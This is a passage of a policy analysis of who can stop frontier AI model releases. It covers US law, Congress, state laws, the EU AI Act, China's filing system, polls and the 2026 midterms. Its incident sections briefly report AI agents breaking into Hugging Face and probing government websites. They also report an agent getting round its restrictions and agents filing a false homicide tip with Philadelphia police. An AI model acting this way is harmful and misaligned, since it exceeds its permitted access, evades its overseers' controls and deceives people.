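In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended judges' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They must now decide for themselves what the law means. This matters to release decisions because the commerce secretary's power over hosted models depends on what counts as an "export". However, *Loper Bright* interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, most of which does not apply to export controls. A judge would still have to interpret the export statute if a company claimed that the secretary had exceeded it, but few companies have wanted to bring that claim.

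Neither doctrine has much effect on government requests, such as those under Executive Order 14409, because a company that agrees to limit a model has little to sue over. The closest legal limit is free-speech law. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. To rely on that ruling, a developer or customer would have to prove coercion and persuade a court that releasing a model is a form of speech.

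Congress used to delegate powers while letting a single house cancel particular uses of them, which gave it a quick way to reverse individual decisions. In 1975 the House used this "legislative veto" to cancel immigration officials' decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student born in Kenya, stay in the country. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

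Congress could not pass a law that lets the commerce secretary withdraw a model but allows the House alone to block the withdrawal by objecting within a week. To block it, both houses would have to pass a joint resolution, and if the president vetoed that, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. This is hard to do. In 2019 both houses passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override. Congress also has a fast procedure for cancelling new agency rules, but it excludes rules aimed at particular parties, so Congress probably could not use it to cancel a letter to one company.

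### What Congress has left

A new statute is the strongest tool, but the president's veto makes it the hardest to use against him. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. The Democrats are also four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill in the Senate.

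Congress's control over funding gives it the most leverage over agencies that want more money, as the export-control bureau did in July 2026. Congress can also bar an agency from spending any money on a stated purpose. It has less leverage over an official who phones a developer to ask for a delay, because the call costs almost nothing.

Democrats will gain subpoena power in January 2027, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested they will issue many subpoenas. Companies usually comply eventually. Officials can resist for longer, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute them and civil lawsuits are slow. A House committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 but did not question him until June 2021.

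A duty to report means Congress does not have to find out what to ask for. The intelligence committees already have the same legal right to information about intelligence activities that the atomic energy committee once had about the nuclear programme. The NSA plays the central part in the federal review of models, but officials might argue that testing a company's product is not an intelligence activity. Congress could settle the question with a sentence in a new statute.

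A sunset clause makes a power expire unless Congress renews it, so the executive has to justify keeping it. A president can sometimes avoid this by using emergency powers. After the 1979 export act lapsed in 2001, presidents used them to keep its regulations in force for most of the next seventeen years. The 2018 act that replaced it has no general expiry date, so Lutnick did not need Congress to renew it before he wrote to Anthropic.

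### Bills that would let somebody stop a release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a programme that tests the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. According to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, nobody could deploy such a model across state lines without complying, and publishing its weights would count as deployment. Developers that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

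The bill as introduced requires developers to take part in testing and hand over what the department asks for, but it does not require them to pass. A developer could therefore cooperate fully, do badly and still release its model, although the department would know the results and could ask Congress for more power. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. A second Republican, Marsha Blackburn, joined as a sponsor in March 2026.

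The FRONTIER Act has made more progress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would require safety assessments, incident reports and outside audits. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding in writing that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the outside auditors were still independent of the industry.

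This would give the secretary a much clearer but narrower power than the ones Lutnick relied on. For example, a disputed way around Fable 5's filters would probably not have counted as an imminent catastrophe. The bill also covers internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys several other proposals. The table compares the main ones with the two bills above.

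| Proposal | Stage by early December 2026 | Who or what could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | In a Senate committee | The law itself, until the developer joins the testing programme |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; Trahan is revising it | The commerce secretary, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Introduced in both houses | The law itself, which would also pause advanced development until a new agency exists |
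| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress | The homeland security secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Cantwell framework | An outline, not a bill | Independent auditors would check safeguards before release |

Senate negotiators also worked on a bipartisan bill in September, which Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected within days. The draft combined a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation. But senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according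 to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

Most of the proposals that name a decision-maker choose a cabinet secretary. That choice is realistic after *Slaughter*, since an independent commission would have little more protection from the president. These bills could change the secretary's relationship with everyone but the president, because they would require a written finding that Congress and the courts could test.

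The parties may struggle to agree on any of this before 2029, while Trump can still veto it. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November. Congress also has trouble organising itself. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost the race to lead the Senate Democrats. A new caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to investigate AI incidents quickly, but caucuses are voluntary groups and cannot issue subpoenas.

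### The attempt to override state laws

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law, but a president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. Congress has so far refused to do it for him. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The administration then tried several indirect routes, described in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department group to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override parts of a law like Colorado's. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the FTC has no such power. Colorado had already replaced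 its law with a weaker one before any court ruled.

Informal pressure also worked in Utah. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader, calling a frontier AI bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Fiefia defeated a sitting senator in the June primary and plans to bring the bill back.

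Trade groups have a reasonable argument for one national rule. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warns that differing state requirements burden small companies most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure rests on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The argument about small companies is also weaker for frontier laws, which mostly apply to developers with very large training runs or revenues.

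Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a three-year freeze on some state laws in a June draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois's new law and several Californian ones would survive. This disagreement supports a warning from 203 state legislators that companies would use the clause in court. Fiefia objected to the length of the freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

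The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would remain in force and the federal law would override weaker ones. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law that differs from the federal one is stricter.

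### What the state laws can do

| Measure | Status | What it asks for | Can an official block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports, confidential summaries of internal use | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature passed it in May 2026 | Transparency and accountability for the largest models | No |
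| California SB 813 | Bill from 2025 | Voluntary certification by private bodies that the state approves | No |
| California AB 1405 | Bill from 2025 | Registration and conduct rules for AI auditors | No |

SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the people who check models. As introduced, SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection when victims sued over harm from their models. Developers without a certificate could still have launched models, but at greater legal risk. AB 1405 would have let the state keep a public register of auditors and collect complaints about them, which might help with outside evaluators' conflicts of interest.

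The legislatures of California and New York both voted to ban dangerous releases, but their governors were unwilling to interfere with release decisions. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to the law California had since enacted, and the ban was dropped.

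### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the broadest statutory power over releases in any democracy. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which is part of its digital department and has no legal independence from the commissioners.

Developers do not need permission to launch. They must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets, or is certain to meet, the test for "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, and many rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they do. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in several steps:

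1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the act or to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market.
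4. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million.

A scientific panel of independent experts can start this process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission selects the experts and decides whether to act on their alert. Still, the alert gives outsiders a formal way to warn the Commission about a danger, which the researchers at CAISSI lack.

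The Meroni doctrine, named after an Italian steel company, is part of the reason the EU did not set up an independent AI agency. In 1958 the European Court of Justice held that the executive of the Coal and Steel Community could delegate clearly defined tasks to outside bodies, but not wide discretion to make policy. The court relaxed this in 2014, when it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions and judges could review the decision. An EU agency could probably decide whether a model passes a detailed test, but it could hardly weigh a model's benefits against its dangers for the whole continent. For the same reason, the European Medicines Agency evaluates new drugs, but the Commission formally approves them.

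European and American judges both distrust independent bodies with wide discretion, and both legal systems make an exception for the central bank. The EU treaties guarantee the European Central Bank's independence, so giving an AI agency equal protection would probably require a treaty change, which every member state would have to accept.

European commissioners are well insulated from national governments, whose instructions they may not take. The European Parliament approves them as a group and can dismiss them as a group, though that would be an extreme response to a decision about one AI model. Dismissal requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. No motion to dismiss a Commission has ever passed, although the Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 when it expected to lose one. In July 2025 Ursula von der Leyen's Commission survived a motion by 360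 votes to 175.

Parliament can also question commissioners, set up an inquiry and cut budgets, but it cannot reverse a recall or order one. It has more control over general rules. For example, either Parliament or the member states' ministers can block a Commission change to the 10²⁵ threshold within a set period. This power resembles the legislative veto that Congress lost in *Chadha*. A developer can challenge a recall or a fine in the EU's General Court.

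### China's filing system

China has gone furthest in requiring approval before launch. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This filing works much like a licence, because the company cannot properly launch the service until officials accept it.

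The company first tests its own service against a national standard. Under technical guidance from 2024, it should use a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of these questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. The provincial office then examines the application and runs tests before passing the application to the national regulator, which had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

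Many of the questions concern politics (including threats to the socialist system), discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. Regulators therefore learn little from the process about whether a model can hack a bank. But it does show that a government can examine hundreds of services before launch and write down numerical standards for them, which the American administration has been unwilling to do in public.

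China's Cyberspace Administration has almost no insulation from the country's leaders. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping heads. The regulator and six other government bodies wrote the 2023 rules without a vote in the National People's Congress, and the congress does not overrule the party leadership. A company can sue over an administrative decision, but Chinese courts cannot strike down the rules it was based on.

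The rules also have gaps. They exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can use a powerful model internally without filing it. They also regulate services rather than model weights, so a developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot can publish its weights for the rest of the world to run.

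## Whether public pressure reaches release decisions

Unlike China's internet regulator, American politicians have to face voters, and they did so in November 2026 after months of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). But there is little evidence that public opinion has changed any decision to release or withhold a frontier model. It has had far more effect on data centres, which usually need permits from officials who answer to local voters, while American developers need no permit to launch a model.

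### What Americans told pollsters

If a large majority of the public favors caution, politicians may write a law, and executives who fear such a law may hold a model back. Most Americans want more caution. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in a late September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults said "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow".

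Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most wanted slower development but also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Those views are compatible in principle, but they give little guidance to an official who believes delaying a model would help a Chinese rival.

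Answers also depend heavily on the alternatives offered. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a think tank's online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems. Respondents preferred the ban by 63 percent to 17. When the alternative was compulsory safety measures, 66 percent chose those and only 21 percent chose the ban.

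Americans agree much less about who should be in charge. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found them almost evenly split in December 2025. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a later Fox poll that had a separate question about each body, so the answers add up to more than 100 percent. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers only the federal and state governments.

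| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, nobody about 10% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026; 1,330 adults | Should the federal government or state governments take the lead on regulation? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
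| Balara | 15–18 May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Should the government or companies lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |

None of these questions was about a particular release. "The federal government" could mean Congress, the commerce secretary or the testing centre, and only Fox's December poll distinguished between Congress and the president. In that poll, just 11 percent wanted the president to oversee AI, although his officials have made most of the federal decisions so far.

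Policy clearly differs from majority opinion on whether government safety reviews should be compulsory. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 65 percent preferred a compulsory review and 22 percent a voluntary one. Among Republicans, 62 percent preferred the compulsory review and 24 percent the voluntary one. President Trump had signed the order for voluntary reviews eight days before the poll began, and they are still voluntary. Neither party has much to gain from this difference yet. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 23 percent trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more and 39 percent trust neither.

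Some campaigners want to make public approval a formal condition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that such systems could be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". A few weeks earlier, the institute had surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). However, the statement does not specify whether a poll, an election or a vote in Congress would count as buy-in. A poll would be a poor choice, given how far support for a ban moved in June when the alternative changed.

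### The midterm elections

An election can affect releases by changing who writes the laws. AI companies and their investors spent heavily to influence who won, mostly through two networks of political committees. The table combines election results from NDTV Profit with funding details from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
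|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| **Main funders** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action; other supporters of AI safety |
| **Spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates who won** | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled at the time | 10 of 17 |

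The win rates are poor evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. According to an analysis by The Intercept, reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost the June primary. Other state legislators may have learned that writing an AI law can attract well-funded opposition.

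Leading the Future's allies had less success in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a closely linked group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First's results were more favorable to regulation, but Anthropic has given the group money, so a developer is helping to choose the legislators who will oversee it.

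Voters were more concerned with data centres than with AI models. They approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In the NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher.

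Survey researchers writing in The Conversation polled 1,000 adults in August. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. This association does not show that data centres changed anybody's vote, and it is even weaker evidence of what voters think of staged release.

Officials did respond to voters on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Some permits continued for a while, and voters still replaced him. His reversal is the clearest example of public anger changing an AI-related decision that year. Residents knew where a data centre would go and which officials could refuse it, whereas most people learn about a model when the company launches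 it.

### What changes in Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, without enough votes to override a veto. They plan many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes Trump's promise to "become Mr. Veto", though he added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047.

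Oversight will probably change before the law does. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can refuse for now, but from January the new majority can subpoena the records. Democrats could also attach AI provisions to spending or defence bills that Trump would find awkward to veto.

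Senate Democrats also gain influence over appointments, because new cabinet members will need some of their votes. They could ask the next nominee for commerce secretary to promise to give Congress the evidence behind any order like the one against Anthropic. The promise would not be legally binding, but breaking it would make later dealings with the Senate harder.

### Employees

A company needs its employees' work, and employees often know what it is about to launch. The best evidence of their influence in 2026 concerns a political donation. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out of the second donation amid what NDTV Profit describes as massive pushback from OpenAI's staff after the campaign against Bores. There is no comparable public example of employees stopping a launch.

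In September, an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause in development. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for a slower pace. This sequence does not show that the resignation changed their minds, and Anthropic's Amodei had already called in June for a government power to block releases. The Los Angeles Times reports that some critics saw the executives' calls as an attempt to please investors before their companies' share listings and to prepare for a less friendly Congress, rather than as a change of heart.

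Staff who speak out may lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, and they dispute its reasons. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Republican senator Chuck Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons, would protect employees who report safety risks to the government and override non-disclosure agreements that keep them silent. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 69 percent supported the bill after reading arguments for and against it. The bill would get warnings to officials sooner, but officials would still need the power to act on them.

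### The summer and autumn of 2026

The Los Angeles Times reported that by October, AI agents had interfered with targets including US government websites and healthcare data. These incidents offer a rough test of whether bad publicity makes companies or governments hold back AI releases.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
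| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| Early September | The Anthropic engineer resigns; Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into the break-in |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development |
| By 14 September | Trump rejects new guardrails |
| 20–25 September | Another OpenAI agent gets round its restrictions; the company pauses work on its most capable models |
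| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29–30 September | Companies sign the White House Accord; an official confirms an FTC investigation |

OpenAI could not have kept the July incident quiet, because Hugging Face had already reported it. The August pause therefore followed both a serious internal discovery and a month of publicity, and the dates don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI attributed the September pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to earlier cases in which agents had probed government websites. If OpenAI's account is right, its staff were reacting mainly to what they had found.

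The incidents cannot explain the main state laws on frontier models, which legislators in California, New York and Illinois had all passed before July.

The FTC is investigating possible harm to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Baker Botts places the investigation in a wave of enforcement that followed the break-ins, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which would mean the disclosure did not prompt it. The FTC is expected to demand documents and executives' testimony, which could make companies more careful about later launches. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned companies against using safety fears to obtain rules that keep out competitors. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss him if he pursues the case too hard. Hawley's inquiry may bring out more facts, but one senator cannot order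 a company to change a release.

Trump resisted the pressure to regulate, telling voters not to "kill the Golden Goose", his name for AI and data centres. In the September AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. The accord came about two weeks after he rejected guardrails. It could have been a concession to public worry or an attempt to avoid a law, and the order of events fits both explanations.

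The White House has been firmer about disclosure. In October Anthropic revealed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notification and repair were "not optional", the Los Angeles Times reports. This demand applied only after incidents and gave nobody outside the company a say over the next release.

### Investors, customers and rivals

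Investors could demand a delay if an incident threatened the value of their shares. Pointer notes that OpenAI both shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and postponed its share listing, but there is no public evidence that one decision led to the other. After the midterms, Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* described investors as rattled by the prospect that restrictions would slow the construction that the AI boom depends on, so their pressure was more likely to favour growth than caution.

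Customers have also pushed for release. Legion sued to get Fable 5 back, and security executives asked the government to restore access. The government is also a large customer. At a San Francisco investment event in October, an analyst from the data company PitchBook told founders that $13.5 billion of US defence spending would go to autonomous systems and AI. A company that withholds a model may lose some of that business to a rival. Under its own policy, Anthropic no longer promises to delay when a less careful competitor is close behind.

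Rivalry with China adds a public argument for release. Trump says that slowing down would give China an advantage, and most people in the CBS poll agreed that America should stay ahead. But staying ahead may not be the public's top priority. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" did not resonate with voters where her party needed it to.

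Industry also has an advantage in Congress because blocking a bill takes far fewer votes than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A network that persuades a few senators can therefore do more to preserve the present arrangement than a large poll majority can do to change it.

A president may be able to influence a company board that the public has no way to question. In November, Trump lobbied the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned during a scandal. Lau and colleagues report that the company reinstated him eleven days after he left. The case shows that a president can lobby directors directly, but it did not involve releasing a model, and the board may have had its own reasons for reinstating Huang.

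### Is the public a good judge of AI risk?

Supporters of public pressure argue that small groups get used to dangers that outsiders would not accept, and they can point to the aviation regulators who let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. Outsiders don't need to understand how a model works internally to object when the company developing it writes the safety rules and also decides whether the company has followed them.

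The best-known case for insulating regulators from public pressure comes from Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the Supreme Court. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he argued that alarmed voters and legislators push regulators to spend huge sums on small risks while larger ones get little attention. One of his examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, a swamp where no children played. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year, and a further $9.3 million would have raised that to 245 days. Breyer proposed that a small, respected group of civil servants, partly protected from politics, set priorities across different risks.

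Opinion changed little between the 2026 polls, which counts against the strongest version of this argument, that opinion swings with every headline. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed largely the same people in early spring and again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, a change within the margin of error. The second round ended the day before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely Hugging Face attackers, so it could not measure the reaction to that news, but the AP-NORC figure for September was also very close to Pew's from February. Opinion has moved over longer periods. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI had cooled after two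 years of improvement.

The evidence better supports Breyer's worry about priorities. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 49 to 61 percent between the two Annenberg surveys, and data centres then dominated AI politics in the midterms. A politician who responded only to that opposition would restrict data centres and leave decisions about dangerous releases to the companies. The polls also show little about how people judge the risk of a rare catastrophe. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 84 percent agreed that Congress should deal with the risk of losing control of AI, but the institute had first told them that the risk was serious.

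Small groups can also overreact, as the commerce secretary may have done with Fable 5. Public opinion looks steady enough to guide general choices, such as whether to require review before release. It is much less useful for judging a single model within a few days, when most people have not seen the test results.

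## Ways for the public to take part, and what trials found

A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen by lot or to mirror the population, that studies a question and gives a judgement. Its members get evidence and expert advice, which poll respondents usually lack. Since 2023, companies and universities have tried mini-publics and other ways of involving the public in AI, but they have nearly always asked people how a chatbot should behave. No developer is known to have let the public decide whether to release a frontier model.

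| What the public decides | Example | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| How a model behaves | Which principles a chatbot follows | Trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
| The threshold for release | How dangerous a model must be before only trusted partners may use it | Little; outsiders helped to write the European procedure for setting thresholds |
| A single release | Whether Mythos should go on general sale | No known trial; Cambridge, Massachusetts, settled a similar question about DNA research |
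| Review afterwards | Whether the government was right to take Fable 5 offline | Mostly informal complaints |

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in research on "democratic" AI, which focuses almost exclusively on how developers build a system. Companies have a financial reason to prefer questions about behaviour. Changing how a chatbot answers costs them little, but a public vote against a launch could cost them months of revenue.

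### Voting on a chatbot's principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for judging the model's answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write one. Participants proposed principles on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on one another's ideas (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but it left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends.

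The researchers wanted principles that people with different outlooks could accept. They used software to sort participants into two groups by opinion, then scored each proposal by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A proposal with 90 percent support in one group and 50 percent in the other scores 0.45, while one with 70 percent in both scores 0.49. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a proposal equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each.

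*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is partly right because, although either group could block a proposal, a minority spread across both groups could not.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and helping people with disabilities more. The model trained on it performed about as well in language and mathematics as the other, and showed less bias in all nine areas of a standard test. But the researchers could not directly measure whether the model followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this.

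The trial had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. Its staff wrote that one with comments from outside experts but no comparable public vote.

The format also limited what participants could decide. The researchers removed ideas the training method could not carry out, such as a demand that AI report illegal activity. They rewrote the rest as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". Participants could not have used such an instruction to say that the model was too dangerous to release.

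### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one winning team produced guidelines with more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information. But in each of that team's sessions, a small group strongly opposed any limit on what a chatbot may answer and was outvoted.

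Some teams found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Many also found that participants often changed their views, sometimes from one day to the next. National polls on regulation were much steadier in 2026, perhaps because people have firmer views on whether companies need rules than on how a chatbot should handle a particular request.

OpenAI formed a team to continue the work. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies with about 1,000 people. The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In August 2025 the company published results from an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 chatbot requests, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI had another AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

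OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Participants also never read the Model Spec itself.

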